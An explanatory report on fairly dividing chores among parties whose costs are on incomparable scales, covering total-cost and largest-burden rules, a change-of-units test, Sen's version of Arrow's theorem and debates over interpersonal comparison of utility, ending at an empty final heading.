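# Sharing out tasks fairly when the parties' costs cannot be compared

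## The problem, and what a cost number can mean

Fair division is the study, in mathematics, economics and computer science, of how to share things among parties who value them differently. It goes back to the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus, and its textbook cases involve things people want, such as a cake or an inheritance. Chore division, which involves things people would rather avoid, was first posed as a problem by Martin Gardner in 1978, according to *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Chores* (2020). It arises when a job must be done and several parties could do it. For example, members of a household split the cooking and cleaning, port terminals assign container trips to trucking companies, and dispatchers send vehicles to pickups.

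A chore-division problem has a list of tasks and a set of parties that can receive them, such as people, firms, robots or programs. Each task must go whole to one party. The tasks a party receives form its bundle, and an assignment is a complete list of who does what. Each party has a cost function, which gives a number to every bundle the party might receive. A higher number means a worse outcome for that party.

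*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) is written for engineers who run shared systems such as power grids and road networks. It defines a party's costs so that one outcome's cost is no higher than another's exactly when the party likes the first outcome at least as much. This definition constrains how a party's own costs compare with one another, but not how they compare with anyone else's.

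Most work on chores assumes that costs are additive, meaning that the cost of a bundle is the sum of the costs of its tasks. This saves a lot of effort, because each party states one number per task instead of one per bundle. But the assumption is often slightly wrong. *Kajibuntan* (Igarashi and Yokoyama, 2023), which describes a web app that helps Japanese couples divide their housework, reports that some chores go together, so that whoever buys the groceries can also cook more efficiently. A bundle can also cost more than the sum of its tasks, for instance when switching between them takes time. This report assumes additive costs unless stated otherwise.

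Suppose two parties, A and B, must do three tasks, x, y and z, between them. A puts its costs at 6 hours for x, 3 for y and 1 for z. B puts its costs at 20 points for x, 50 for y and 30 for z.

### Why two cost numbers may not line up

The obvious problem with A and B is that they measure different things, which is common in mixed groups. A courier thinks in hours, a delivery robot's software tracks battery charge, and a subcontractor quotes a price. A tenth of a battery can't be converted into minutes of the courier's time unless someone supplies an exchange rate. Sometimes there is a sensible common quantity, but nobody can measure it well. Shilov and colleagues give the example of a farm's yield as a function of the water it receives, which depends on complex models and unknown parameters.

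Parties may also use private scales, such as points or ratings, so two people can both say "7 out of 10" and mean different things. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested this on about 3,350 people recruited online. They included calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, so that any spread in the answers would come from how people use the scale. They found substantial differences, which correlated with demographic characteristics. Their subject was well-being, but a rating of how unpleasant a task is has the same form and probably the same weakness.

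Early users of the chore-sharing app Kajibuntan had trouble with "disutility", the economist's word for cost. So the app has users enter how long each chore takes them and click an icon for like, neutral or dislike. It then multiplies the time in minutes by 1, 2 or 3. Half an hour of a chore you like scores 30, and half an hour of one you dislike scores 90. The designers chose these multipliers, and comparing the two partners' scores requires assuming that "dislike" is equally strong for both. The app's pie charts avoid this comparison by showing each user their share of the total workload, by their own scores.

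A mismatch is hardest to see when the parties measure the same thing in the same unit, but each unit is a greater burden to one of them. Hours are the standard example. Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, used data from a ride-hailing platform where drivers bid for trips and passengers choose between rides with different prices and waiting times. Passengers who pay more to wait less reveal how much money their time is worth to them, and the researchers found that this value differs between consumers. An earlier version, *The value of time*, reported that the value was 16% lower outside working hours than during them, and attributed most of the variation to individual differences rather than place or time of day. Money has the same problem, since an expense that one firm could easily absorb could bankrupt another.

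In *Fair Distribution*, the economist Hervé Moulin gives the example of a pregnant woman and an elderly man who eat the same amount but end up unequally nourished. A planner who cares about nourishment has to know the function that relates food to nourishment for each of them. Moulin treats such functions as objective facts about people's needs. But how much a task burdens someone is often a matter of their own judgement, so it is harder for others to establish.

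### What each kind of scale allows

Before relating one party's cost numbers to another's, it helps to know which conclusions a single party's numbers can support. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the usual classification, which sorts scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing the information they record. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) argues that because inches and centimetres are equally legitimate measures of length, one should rely only on conclusions that hold in both.

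Narens (1981) gives the definitions in compact form. Suppose φ is one proper way of attaching numbers to the things in question. On an ordinal scale, every strictly increasing transformation of φ is equally proper. On an interval scale the alternatives are rφ + s, with r positive and s any number. On a ratio scale they are only the multiples rφ, again with r positive. (Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, on which numbers are mere labels, like those on football shirts. Costs at least have an order, so it does not matter here.)

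The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is the classic ordinal scale. A mineral ranks above another if it can scratch it, with talc at 1 and diamond at 10. Any other numbering with the same order would do as well, so sums and the sizes of the gaps have no meaning. If A's costs of 6, 3 and 1 for tasks x, y and z were only ordinal, 6, 5 and 4 would record them equally well. But x costs more than y and z together in the original numbers (6 against 4) and less in the new ones (6 against 9). A ranking of single tasks therefore does not determine the ranking of bundles.

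The remedy is to ask the parties to compare bundles directly. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores*, study methods that use only answers to which of two bundles is less costly. Their reason is that effort, inconvenience and time pressure make it hard for people to give stable numbers for a workload, though the same people may reliably say which of two workloads is worse. Exact numbers can also reveal things a party would rather keep private, such as its abilities or its other opportunities.

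Temperature in Centigrade or Fahrenheit is on an interval scale, and so are calendar dates. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Centigrade equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings 50, 68 and 86 are 18 degrees apart. Ratios do change, because the two scales put zero at different temperatures, so 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. If a party's costs are on an interval scale, we can say that two changes would hurt it equally, but not that one bundle is twice as bad as another.

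Length, weight and periods of time are measured on ratio scales, where we can choose only the size of the unit. If we convert A's 6, 3 and 1 hours to 360, 180 and 60 minutes, x still takes twice as long as y. We can do all the ordinary arithmetic with such numbers.

The type of scale depends more on how something is measured than on what is measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mentions other hardness tests, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, that use a ratio scale. Stevens also conceded that researchers who average ordinal data, against the rules, often get useful results. His classification can be used to identify which conclusions depend on the numbering, but some of those conclusions may still be roughly right.

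An additive cost function has a fixed zero, the cost of doing none of the tasks, and only its unit can be chosen freely. Suppose A added 5 to each of its figures. Then y would cost 8 and z would cost 6, which makes 14, but the bundle of both would cost 4 + 5 = 9, so the costs would no longer be additive. If we accept B's figures, B's points form a ratio scale just as A's hours do, and y is two and a half times as bad for B as x. The zero marks only the absence of these three tasks, so a party that already has a full working day starts from the same zero as one with nothing to do.

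Each party's costs can be measured on a ratio scale even if the two scales are unrelated. A statement that relates one party's cost to another's, such as "A bears more than B", is an interpersonal comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes the features of the numbers that carry information from those that are artefacts of the scale. If A's costs for two tasks are 6 and 3, we learn that the first is twice as costly to A as the second, but the fact that A's 6 is smaller than B's 20 looks like an artefact. Some economists hold that every interpersonal comparison is meaningless.

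### Two rules for choosing an assignment

Many people who have to divide tasks use one of two rules. The total-cost rule picks the assignment that minimises c₁ + c₂ + …, the sum of the parties' costs. Philosophers call it the utilitarian rule and associate it with Jeremy Bentham. The largest-burden rule, also called minimax, picks the assignment that minimises max(c₁, c₂, …), the cost to the worst-off party. John Rawls inspired this rule, although he judged people's positions by their share of basic goods such as income and liberties, not by their welfare.

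The two can disagree even when everybody uses the same unit. For example, two robots must each reach one of two goals. The first robot is 1 metre from the left goal and 5 from the right. The second is 5 metres from the left and 8 from the right.

| Assignment | First robot | Second robot | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goes left, second goes right | 1 m | 8 m | 9 m | 8 m |
| First goes right, second goes left | 5 m | 5 m | 10 m | 5 m |

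The first robot goes left under the total-cost rule and right under the largest-burden rule, which adds one metre to the total distance. *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses both rules on this sort of problem, with distance as the cost, and treats the total-cost rule as the efficient choice and the largest-burden rule as the fairer one.

Which rule suits depends partly on who bears the costs. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) recommends the lowest total cost for a fleet with one owner, who pays for all the vehicles and doesn't care how the cost is divided among them. If the vehicles belong to different people, ignoring that division is hard to justify. The largest-burden rule is also flawed because it considers only the highest cost, so everyone else's costs could double without affecting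 the choice, as long as they stayed below it. A common fix is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off party, then the third, and so on.

*Fair task allocation in transportation* (Ye, Zhang and Dekker, 2015) describes a scheme for the port of Rotterdam in which trucks with idle time between their regular trips would be paid to carry containers from one terminal to another. The planner does not know what a job is worth to each trucking company, and the companies are unlikely to reveal it, so the method counts jobs instead. It first gets as many jobs done as possible, then spreads them as evenly as it can, and then looks for the lowest total payment. Because the jobs bring income, the worst-off company is the one with the fewest. In a small example with five jobs and three companies, the most even feasible split is one, one and three. Two assignments achieve it, with total payments of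 125 and 105, and the method chooses the one at 105. Counting jobs treats each one as worth the same to every company, which Ye and colleagues consider reasonable for trucks that would otherwise stand idle.

Both rules need interpersonal comparisons. Adding costs assumes that a unit of cost counts equally for every party, and finding the worst-off party assumes that the parties' cost levels can be compared. Shilov and colleagues think engineers often make the first assumption without noticing, and they mention very long waits for ride-hailing customers in remote areas as one possible result.

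### Eight ways to share three tasks

With two parties and three tasks there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments, few enough to list. (With 100 tasks there would be 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number.) Each row gives both parties' costs, each in its own unit.

| A does | B does | A's cost (hours) | B's cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | x, y, z | 0 | 100 |
| z | x, y | 1 | 70 |
| y | x, z | 3 | 50 |
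| y, z | x | 4 | 20 |
| x | y, z | 6 | 80 |
| x, z | y | 7 | 50 |
| x, y | z | 9 | 30 |
| x, y, z | nothing | 10 | 0 |

Applying the two rules directly to these figures treats one hour as equal to one point, and the choice changes if A reports in minutes.

We can rule out some rows without comparing A's costs with B's. If A does x while B does y and z, the costs are 6 hours and 80 points. If they swap, the costs are 4 hours and 20 points, which is better for both. The swapped assignment also beats the two in which A does x and one other task. Economists call an assignment Pareto-optimal if no other would help one party without hurting another, and five of the eight qualify.

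Among those five, every gain for one party is a loss for the other. Suppose A does only y. Moving z from B to A as well would add one hour to A's work and spare B 30 points. Then moving x too would add six more hours and spare B only 20 points. The first move is better because it adds less work for A and spares B more points. But whether even the first move is worth making depends on how many of B's points an hour of A's time is worth, which has not been specified.

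Suppose they stop there, with A giving up four hours to do y and z, and B doing only x, the task it minds least. A might complain that it carries more than B, and B might answer that 20 points is a heavy load. The question is which of the eight possible assignments is fair.

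## Testing whether a fairness rule depends on the units

A and B could try applying one of the two rules to their figures as they stand, counting one hour the same as one point. If A does all three tasks, the costs are 10 for A and 0 for B, so the total and the largest burden are both 10. Every other division has a total of at least 24 and a largest burden of at least 20, so both rules give A all three tasks.

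If B marks the tasks out of 10 instead of 100, its costs for x, y and z become 2, 5 and 3. B still ranks the eight assignments in the same order, but both rules now give y and z to A and x to B, with a total of 6 and a largest burden of 4. If B instead divides its original points by 1,000, both rules give B all three tasks, because together they count as 0.1 for B, while the lightest task alone counts as 1 for A.

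The change-of-units test checks whether a rule still picks the same assignment when one party's costs are expressed in different units. Both rules fail it, because they pick a different assignment when B's costs are converted, even though B's preferences stay the same.

We can work out which assignment a rule chooses for every possible exchange rate between hours and points. With additive costs, the total-cost rule gives each task to the party with the lower converted cost. Task x costs A 6 hours and B 20 points, so A gets it only if an hour counts as fewer than 20/6 = 3⅓ points. The thresholds for y and z are 16⅔ and 30 points. The largest-burden rule has different thresholds, which we find by comparing whole assignments.

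| A does | Total-cost rule picks this if an hour counts as | Largest-burden rule picks this if an hour counts as |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | more than 30 points | more than 100 points |
| z | 16⅔ to 30 points | 23⅓ to 100 points |
| y | never | 12½ to 23⅓ points |
| y, z | 3⅓ to 16⅔ points | 2 to 12½ points |
| x, y, z | fewer than 3⅓ points | fewer than 2 points |

Until someone fixes the exchange rate, the largest-burden rule excludes only the three assignments already ruled out because another was better for both parties. Either rule also gives less work to a party that reports its costs in larger numbers. For example, if A reported in minutes, an hour would count as 60 points, and A would get only z under the largest-burden rule and nothing under the total-cost rule.

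We don't need the exact exchange rate, though. If we are sure that an hour is worth between 4 and 12 points, both rules give y and z to A. The economist Amartya Sen developed this idea in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), where he complained that earlier writers had treated people's welfare as either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes Sen's alternative, which ranks one option above another only if it does better at every exchange rate the evidence allows. Some pairs of options will stay unranked, but the ranking may still be enough to make a choice.

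### Why no comparison of burdens is free of units

Other rules that compare burdens have the same problem. Let A's cost be a and B's cost be b, both positive, and pick any other positive numbers a′ and b′. Multiplying all of A's costs by a′/a and all of B's by b′/b only changes each party's unit, but it turns the pair (a, b) into (a′, b′). So if a verdict on who bears more depends only on the two costs, and no change of units can alter it, it must be the same for every pair of positive costs. "A bears more than B" is then either always true or never true. It cannot always be true under a method that treats the parties alike, because "B bears more than A" would then always be true too, which is a contradiction.

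Changing the units can turn A's 4 hours and B's 20 points into 1 and 1,000, or into 1,000 and 1. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) gives the general principle that a comparison has meaning only if it is true for all the equivalent ways of writing the numbers, or false for all of them.

The proof does not rule out comparisons within one party's own costs. "A would rather do y and z than x" compares 4 hours with 6 hours, and it remains true when those costs are written as 240 and 360 minutes. Rules in which each party judges by its own costs, such as envy-freeness, therefore pass the test, and so does the step that removed three of the eight assignments.

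In *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026) make the same point about games in which each agent tries to lower its own cost. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own decision, so rescaling an agent's costs does not change which outcomes are equilibria. But when the agents share a limited resource, such as power for charging electric cars, there are usually infinitely many equilibria, and somebody has to choose one. The standard choice is the equilibrium at which all agents face the same price for the resource, and this choice changes when one agent's costs are rescaled.

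The proof also leaves out costs of zero. A party with no tasks has a cost of 0 in any unit, so the statement "A has work and B has none" does not depend on the units.

Choosing the assignment with the lowest product of costs, instead of the lowest sum, also gives a unit-free rule. If A's unit changes, the product changes by the same factor in every assignment, so the lowest product stays the lowest. But this is a bad rule for sharing out tasks. The product is 0 whenever one party does nothing, so giving everything to A or everything to B ranks best. Even between two workers with the same costs, the rule ranks a split of 1 hour and 9 hours (product 9) above one of 5 and 5 (product 25). Products of gains, measured from an agreed benchmark, do not have this fault.

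### Four levels of comparability

The change-of-units test checks whether one rule gives the same result after one change to the numbers. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into one decision, theorists start by listing all the changes that should make no difference, then look for the rules whose results stay the same under all of them. Each such list defines a comparability level. The longer the list, the less we can learn from the numbers about how one party's costs relate to another's.

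The two robots from the previous section illustrate the levels. Under the total-cost rule, the first robot would go left, and the robots' costs would be 1 and 8 metres. Under the largest-burden rule, it would go right, and their costs would be 5 metres each.

If only levels are comparable, we can say which robot bears more, but not by how much. We may then apply any increasing function to the costs, as long as it is the same for everyone. Squaring, for example, makes the costs 1 and 64 for left, and 25 and 25 for right. The largest-burden rule still picks right, but the total-cost rule switches to right, because the total is now 50 for right and 65 for left.

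If only differences are comparable, the robots share a unit but each may have its own starting point. We may multiply all costs by the same number and add a separate constant for each robot. Suppose we add 10 to the first robot's costs, perhaps because it has already driven 10 metres today. Left now gives costs of 11 and 8, and right gives 15 and 5. The total-cost rule still picks left (19 against 20), but the largest-burden rule switches to left (11 against 15).

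If both are comparable, all parties must have the same multiplier and the same constant, and the choices under both rules stay the same. If nothing is comparable, each party may have its own multiplier and constant, and both rules fail, as they did for A and B. In the table, c is a party's cost, and the subscript i marks a number that can differ between parties.

| What can be compared | Changes that must make no difference | Total-cost rule | Largest-burden rule |
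|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | c becomes aᵢc + bᵢ | fails | fails |
| Levels only | c becomes f(c), with f increasing | fails | passes |
| Differences only | c becomes ac + bᵢ | passes | fails |
| Both | c becomes ac + b | passes | passes |

Here a and aᵢ are positive. The literature calls these levels cardinal non-comparability, ordinal level comparability, cardinal unit comparability and cardinal full comparability.

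The total-cost rule uses "differences only", but it needs their sizes in a common unit, not just their ranking. Suppose moving a task saves A some effort but adds to B's and C's, and we know only that A's saving is larger than B's increase, which is larger than C's. If the figures are 5, 4 and 3, the move raises the total by 2. If they are 8, 4 and 3, it lowers the total by 1. The ranking is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the total-cost rule favours the move. Roberts proves that a non-dictatorial rule that may use only the ranking of differences between the two options at hand, and that never favours an option everyone finds worse, has to count two people equally and ignore everybody else.

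### Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem assumes that we know only the order in which each person ranks the options. Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if we measure each person's welfare more finely, on an interval scale, as long as we do not compare welfare between people.

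Put in terms of costs and assignments, Sen's theorem applies to two or more parties and at least three assignments. It says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a ranking whatever the parties' cost numbers are.
- The ranking is complete and consistent, so that if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- If every party's cost is lower under P than under Q, the rule ranks P above Q (the weak Pareto condition).
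- The ranking of P and Q depends only on the parties' costs under P and Q (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single party's preferences always decide the ranking (non-dictatorship).
- Multiplying each party's costs by its own positive number, and adding its own constant, never changes the ranking.

This is because the finer measurements drop out when we compare only two assignments at a time. A's costs are 4 for doing y and z and 6 for doing x. Multiplying A's costs by 49.5 and subtracting 197 turns these into 1 and 100. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, show that a change of this kind can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. So we learn only that A prefers doing y and z to doing x. To learn anything from the size of a gap, we need a second gap to compare it with, which takes at least three measurements,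 and the independence condition allows only two.

We are then back in Arrow's situation, where only the parties' rankings matter. For two parties, we can show the rest of the argument with our example, using three assignments from the list of eight.

| Assignment | A does | A's cost (hours) | B's cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | y, z | 4 | 20 |
| Q | x, y, z | 10 | 0 |
| R | x | 6 | 80 |

Suppose the rule treats every conflict between the parties' preferences as a tie. A prefers P to Q and B prefers Q to P, so P ties with Q. A prefers R to Q and B prefers Q to R, so R also ties with Q. By consistency, P must tie with R. But both parties prefer P to R, so P is better under the Pareto condition.

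The rule must therefore side with one party, say A. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) proves that the labels of the assignments don't matter under independence and a Pareto condition. So if the rule sides with A in one conflict, it does so in all of them, and A is a dictator. In the chore problem, A would then give B all the tasks. Arrow's theorem extends the conclusion to any finite number of parties.

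Sen commented that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". A shared zero doesn't help either, if all we know is that it is shared. If we add 1 to both parties' costs, double A's, subtract 1 from both and halve A's, then A's costs end up half a unit higher and B's are unchanged, even though each step only moves the common zero or changes A's private unit. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, in general, a common zero with private units is no better than no comparability at all. Task costs carry slightly more information, because their zero is fixed at "no tasks". The product of costs therefore passes the change-of-units test, and the theorem does not strictly cover it. But the product rule favours giving everything to one party, so this exception is of little use.

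Baccelli's *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022) reports that most theorists now see two ways out, to compare people or to relax the independence condition. Relaxing it slightly is not enough. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if the ranking of any seven of our eight assignments depends only on the costs of those seven, then the ranking of any two depends only on the costs of those two. Relaxing independence therefore helps only if the rule can use the costs of all eight at once.

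The Borda count, an 18th-century voting method, scores each party's favourite assignment 0, the next 1, and so on, with tied assignments getting the average of their scores. The assignment with the lowest total across the parties wins. The rule passes the change-of-units test because it uses only the order of each party's costs. In the example, it gives y and z to A, with a total of 4 against 5.5 for the runner-up.

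This answer depends on the three assignments that we had already ruled out. If we remove them, the remaining five all tie with a score of 4.

Roberts defends the Borda count as an estimate. If we know only the order of a party's preferences, we have no reason to expect any one step in the ranking to be larger than another. But the estimate treats a step in A's ranking as equal to a step in B's, which is an interpersonal comparison. Baccelli argues that, in general, relaxing independence lets in some comparison between people that the full condition would exclude.

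### What each level permits

Once some comparison of the parties' costs is allowed, Arrow's other conditions no longer conflict. Surprisingly few rules satisfy these conditions at each level of comparability, and the theorems identify those rules.

When only differences in cost are comparable, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a rule must be the total-cost rule if it satisfies independence, ignores the parties' names, and prefers any assignment that is better for someone and worse for nobody. The robots show how the proof works. Subtracting a separate constant from each robot's costs leaves the differences unchanged, so we can subtract 1 from all the first robot's costs and 5 from all the second's. Left becomes 0 and 3, and right becomes 4 and 0. Since names make no difference, right is as good as 0 and 4. But 0 and 3 is better than 0 and 4, so left wins, which matches the original totals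 of 9 for left and 10 for right. Other figures may need several rounds of subtracting and swapping, but the assignment with the lower total still wins. If names may matter, the rule can give the parties different weights, but it must still add up their weighted costs.

When only levels are comparable, and names still make no difference, the rule must follow the party at some fixed position, such as the worst-off, the best-off or the one in the middle. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe this as Arrow's dictatorship moved from a person to a rank. Roberts explains that getting from comparable levels to the largest-burden rule takes one more condition, that worse-off parties count for at least as much as better-off ones, which is a mild moral judgement.

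When both levels and differences are comparable, more rules are available. Shilov and colleagues give a family of rules that minimise the average cost plus γ times the amount by which the highest cost exceeds the average, with γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 gives the total-cost rule, and γ = 1 gives the largest-burden rule. For the robots, left scores 4.5 + 3.5γ and right scores 5, so the choice switches from left to right when γ exceeds 1/7.

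Under these mixtures, a party whose own cost is the same either way can reverse the choice. When γ is ½, the first robot goes right. If we add a third robot that must drive 20 metres whatever the other two do, the highest cost is 20 in both cases, so only the average matters and the first robot goes left. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers that if we forbid such reversals, only two kinds of rule remain, given three or more parties and a few mild conditions. One is the total-cost rule, with some freedom in how to break ties. The other is the largest-burden rule, with ties broken by the next-worst-off party.

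Some planners may want a rule that penalises inequality more heavily as it grows, such as minimising the sum of squared costs. Such a rule requires a zero that means the same thing for everyone, as well as comparable levels and differences. The sum of squares is 65 for left and 50 for right, so the rule chooses right. If both robots have already driven 10 metres, counting that distance changes the sums to 445 and 450, and the rule chooses left.

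Shilov and colleagues turn these results into a procedure for engineers. The engineer decides how comparable the costs are, looks up the matching rule in a table and applies it. The engineer can also start from a rule and work out what information it requires. For example, minimising total cost requires enough information to put everyone's costs in one unit.

Their table also lists what an engineer may do with the resulting number besides choosing the lowest. If only differences are comparable, percentages have no meaning. Going from 10 metres to 9 saves 10%, but if the first robot's earlier 10 metres are counted, the same change is from 20 to 19 and saves 5%. An engineer can still say that one change saves three times as much as another. For costs that are not comparable at all, the table lists products of gains from a fixed benchmark, which require a weaker version of independence.

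Hall and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that table, published a similar one in 2026. In the newer table, the largest-burden rule needs full comparability, whereas in the earlier one it needs only comparable levels. The tables are consistent, because Hall and colleagues use only three degrees of comparability, in which nothing, differences, or both levels and differences can be compared, and they assign each rule the weakest degree that supports it. None of the three covers levels alone, so the largest-burden rule is assigned the strongest. Someone reading only the newer table might wrongly conclude that the rule needs a common unit.

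In the example, two yes-or-no questions are enough to apply the largest-burden rule. The first is whether 50 points are a heavier burden on B than 4 hours are on A, and the second is whether 10 hours are a heavier burden on A than 20 points are on B. If both answers are yes, A does y and z and B does x, and nobody has to convert points into hours.

d'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that this makes the largest-burden rule cheaper to use. They thought that once a planner compares people at all, the supposed saving in information is an illusion. Roberts sees more of a difference between kinds of comparison, because most people understand the claim that one person is better off than another, but not the claim that one is three times as well off.

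## Deciding which comparisons can be defended

To apply the total-cost rule or the largest-burden rule to A and B, someone has to say how many of A's hours one of B's points is worth. Let w be that number. If w is 0.1, the 20 points that x costs B weigh as much as 2 hours of A's time, and if w is 1 they weigh as much as 20 hours. The parties' cost numbers don't determine w, and economists have argued since the 1870s about whether anything else can.

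### The sceptical view

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that nobody could discover this if the difference was the same in every direction. This is the change-of-units test applied to feelings. Suppose B minds every task a thousand times as much as A thinks. B still ranks the eight assignments in the same order and finds y two and a half times as bad as x, so A cannot detect the difference from B's choices.

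Robbins (1932) argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", because neither can look into the other's mind to measure what the other feels. Most economists had accepted this conclusion by the 1940s, and Arrow took the same view when he set up his theorem.

Robbins thought that weighing one person's losses against another's was a value judgement, which economics could not confirm, but he was not telling governments to stop doing it. A few years later, replying to a friendly criticism by the economist Roy Harrod, he described the practical implications of their differences as "very slender" (*Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reprinted 1997). Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, finds it inconsistent that many economists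 accepted progressive taxation and national insurance while rejecting, in theory, comparisons between people.

The economist I. M. D. Little thought that the sceptics' argument against comparing people's feelings would also rule out knowing that other people have minds. When we call a man habitually miserable, we mean that he is more miserable than people usually are, so we are comparing him with others. We judge this from how he looks, talks and behaves, and we have the same kind of evidence that he has a mind. Sen (1999) mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we could understand much about other people's feelings without comparing them with our own.

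These replies make it hard to believe that nobody can ever compare two people. But Little's examples are people who are plainly happy or miserable, so they would not help us decide whether w is 0.1 or 0.4.

### Imagining oneself in another's place

The economist John Harsanyi thought we make these comparisons by imagination. A judge pictures doing A's tasks with A's health, skills and tastes, then B's tasks with B's, and asks which would be worse. Economists call this extended sympathy. The judge has to imagine having each person's tastes, because a judge who enjoys cooking would otherwise underrate how much B hates it. If the judge finds doing y as A exactly as bad as doing z as B, then 3 hours equal 30 points and w is 0.1.

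Harsanyi also argued that different judges should reach the same answer, because people's tastes have causes, such as biology and upbringing, and the same psychological laws apply to everyone. Anyone with all of B's characteristics would respond as B does, so judges who knew enough about A and B would agree. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes Harsanyi's view that if two people behave alike in every way we can observe, supposing a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis".

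An imagined preference still belongs to the judge who imagines it. Two judges may both understand perfectly why A and B feel as they do, yet disagree about whether it is worse to be A doing y or B doing z, because one cares most about lost time and the other about boredom. A judge can know what causes B's dislike of a task without knowing how bad it would be to live with that dislike.

One reply is to accept that the judges differ and combine their opinions. Sen notes that Roberts studied this approach in 1995, and that combining the opinions looks like a social choice problem of its own. Even a simple average depends on the units used. If one judge puts w at 0.05 hours per point and another puts it at 1, the average is 0.525, and both rules give A all three tasks. Stated in points per hour, the same opinions are 20 and 1. Their average is 10.5, which makes w about 0.095, and both rules give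 A only y and z. Multiplying the two opinions and taking the square root avoids this, because it gives the same rate in either unit, about 0.22 hours per point or 4.5 points per hour.

The argument is also limited to parties that feel something. A judge cannot imagine being a haulage firm, and a delivery robot may have no experience to imagine. In those cases the judge has to decide whose burden the cost figures represent, such as the drivers' or the robot owner's.

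### How people can agree without being right

If A and B lived together for years, they might well come to agree about which of them minds a chore more. Their agreement would not prove that there is a fact about who minds it more, because two people can agree on every comparison without any such fact, as Narens and Luce (1983) show in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*.

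Suppose A guesses that one of B's points feels like 0.1 of an hour to A, and tells B. B has no reason to object and adopts the matching view, that one of A's hours feels like 10 points. They now agree on how any bundle A could do compares with any bundle B could do. But if A had guessed 1 hour instead and B had accepted that, they would have agreed just as fully. With the first guess, both think A's 4 hours are worse than B's 20 points, and with the second, both think the reverse. Narens and Luce prove that the same kind of agreement is possible under any increasing conversion between the two scales, not only a fixed exchange rate.

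They then consider asking both people which pairs of outcomes, one for each of them, would be best for the two together. If both answer by adding the two utilities, and their answers all agree, the conversion must be a straight line. But any rate is still possible, so w remains open.

Which agreement people reach can depend on who speaks first and on how they adjust to each other. Narens and Luce built a model in which the agreement depends on the order of people's experiences, and they conjectured that the same is true of most plausible ways of adjusting.

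They also proposed a test that needs a third person. Suppose C rates tasks in stars. A and B agree that a point is worth 0.1 of an hour, and B and C agree that a star is worth 5 points. If these rates reflect a fact, A and C should conclude, without B's help, that a star is worth half an hour. If they settle on 2 hours instead, the three rates cannot all be right.

Narens and Luce expected people to fail the test, but they did not run it. Their evidence was the common experience of introducing two friends who then do not get on as we had predicted. Passing the test would not prove much, because three people who grew up with the same ideas about hard work could give consistent answers for that reason alone.

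### Conventions that are not arbitrary

Robbins and others argued that because no evidence settles the comparison, the comparison is impossible. List argues that this does not follow. He calls a comparison underdetermined if the evidence fits several incompatible answers, and indeterminate if, in addition, no fact makes one of those answers correct. Neither means that we cannot make the comparison.

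List models these comparisons on translation, as the philosopher W. V. Quine described it. A speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", as long as we adjust the rest of the translation to fit. Quine thought no evidence could decide between these meanings. People still manage to translate, by following established conventions and preferring simple translations to contrived ones.

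List finds two similar ways to settle comparisons between people. We can decide that certain situations count equally for everyone. For example, A and B might agree that going from no work to a full day's work is an equal loss for anybody. If A counts a full day as 8 hours and B rates it at 80 points, then w is 0.1 hours per point. This is a moral decision, and it holds even if A secretly suffers more.

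We can also assume that something observable reflects burden in the same way for everyone. List's examples include facial expressions, heartbeat and how readily a person picks one option over another. Suppose B's heart rate rises as much during z as A's does during y. If the same rise means the same burden, then 3 hours equal 30 points, and w is again 0.1. A sceptic can reply that the readings would be the same if B suffered ten times as much but B's heart responded a tenth as strongly to each unit of suffering.

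List describes three possible responses to the sceptic. A realist believes that burden affects everyone's heart rate in the same way. A pragmatist does not claim to know this, but thinks it is bad science to assume that people differ without a reason. Others refuse to assume either. The pragmatist's answer seems enough for sharing out tasks if the measure is good. Heart rate probably is not a good measure, because it would reflect the effort of carrying boxes but not the boredom of filing.

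### Looking for a common unit

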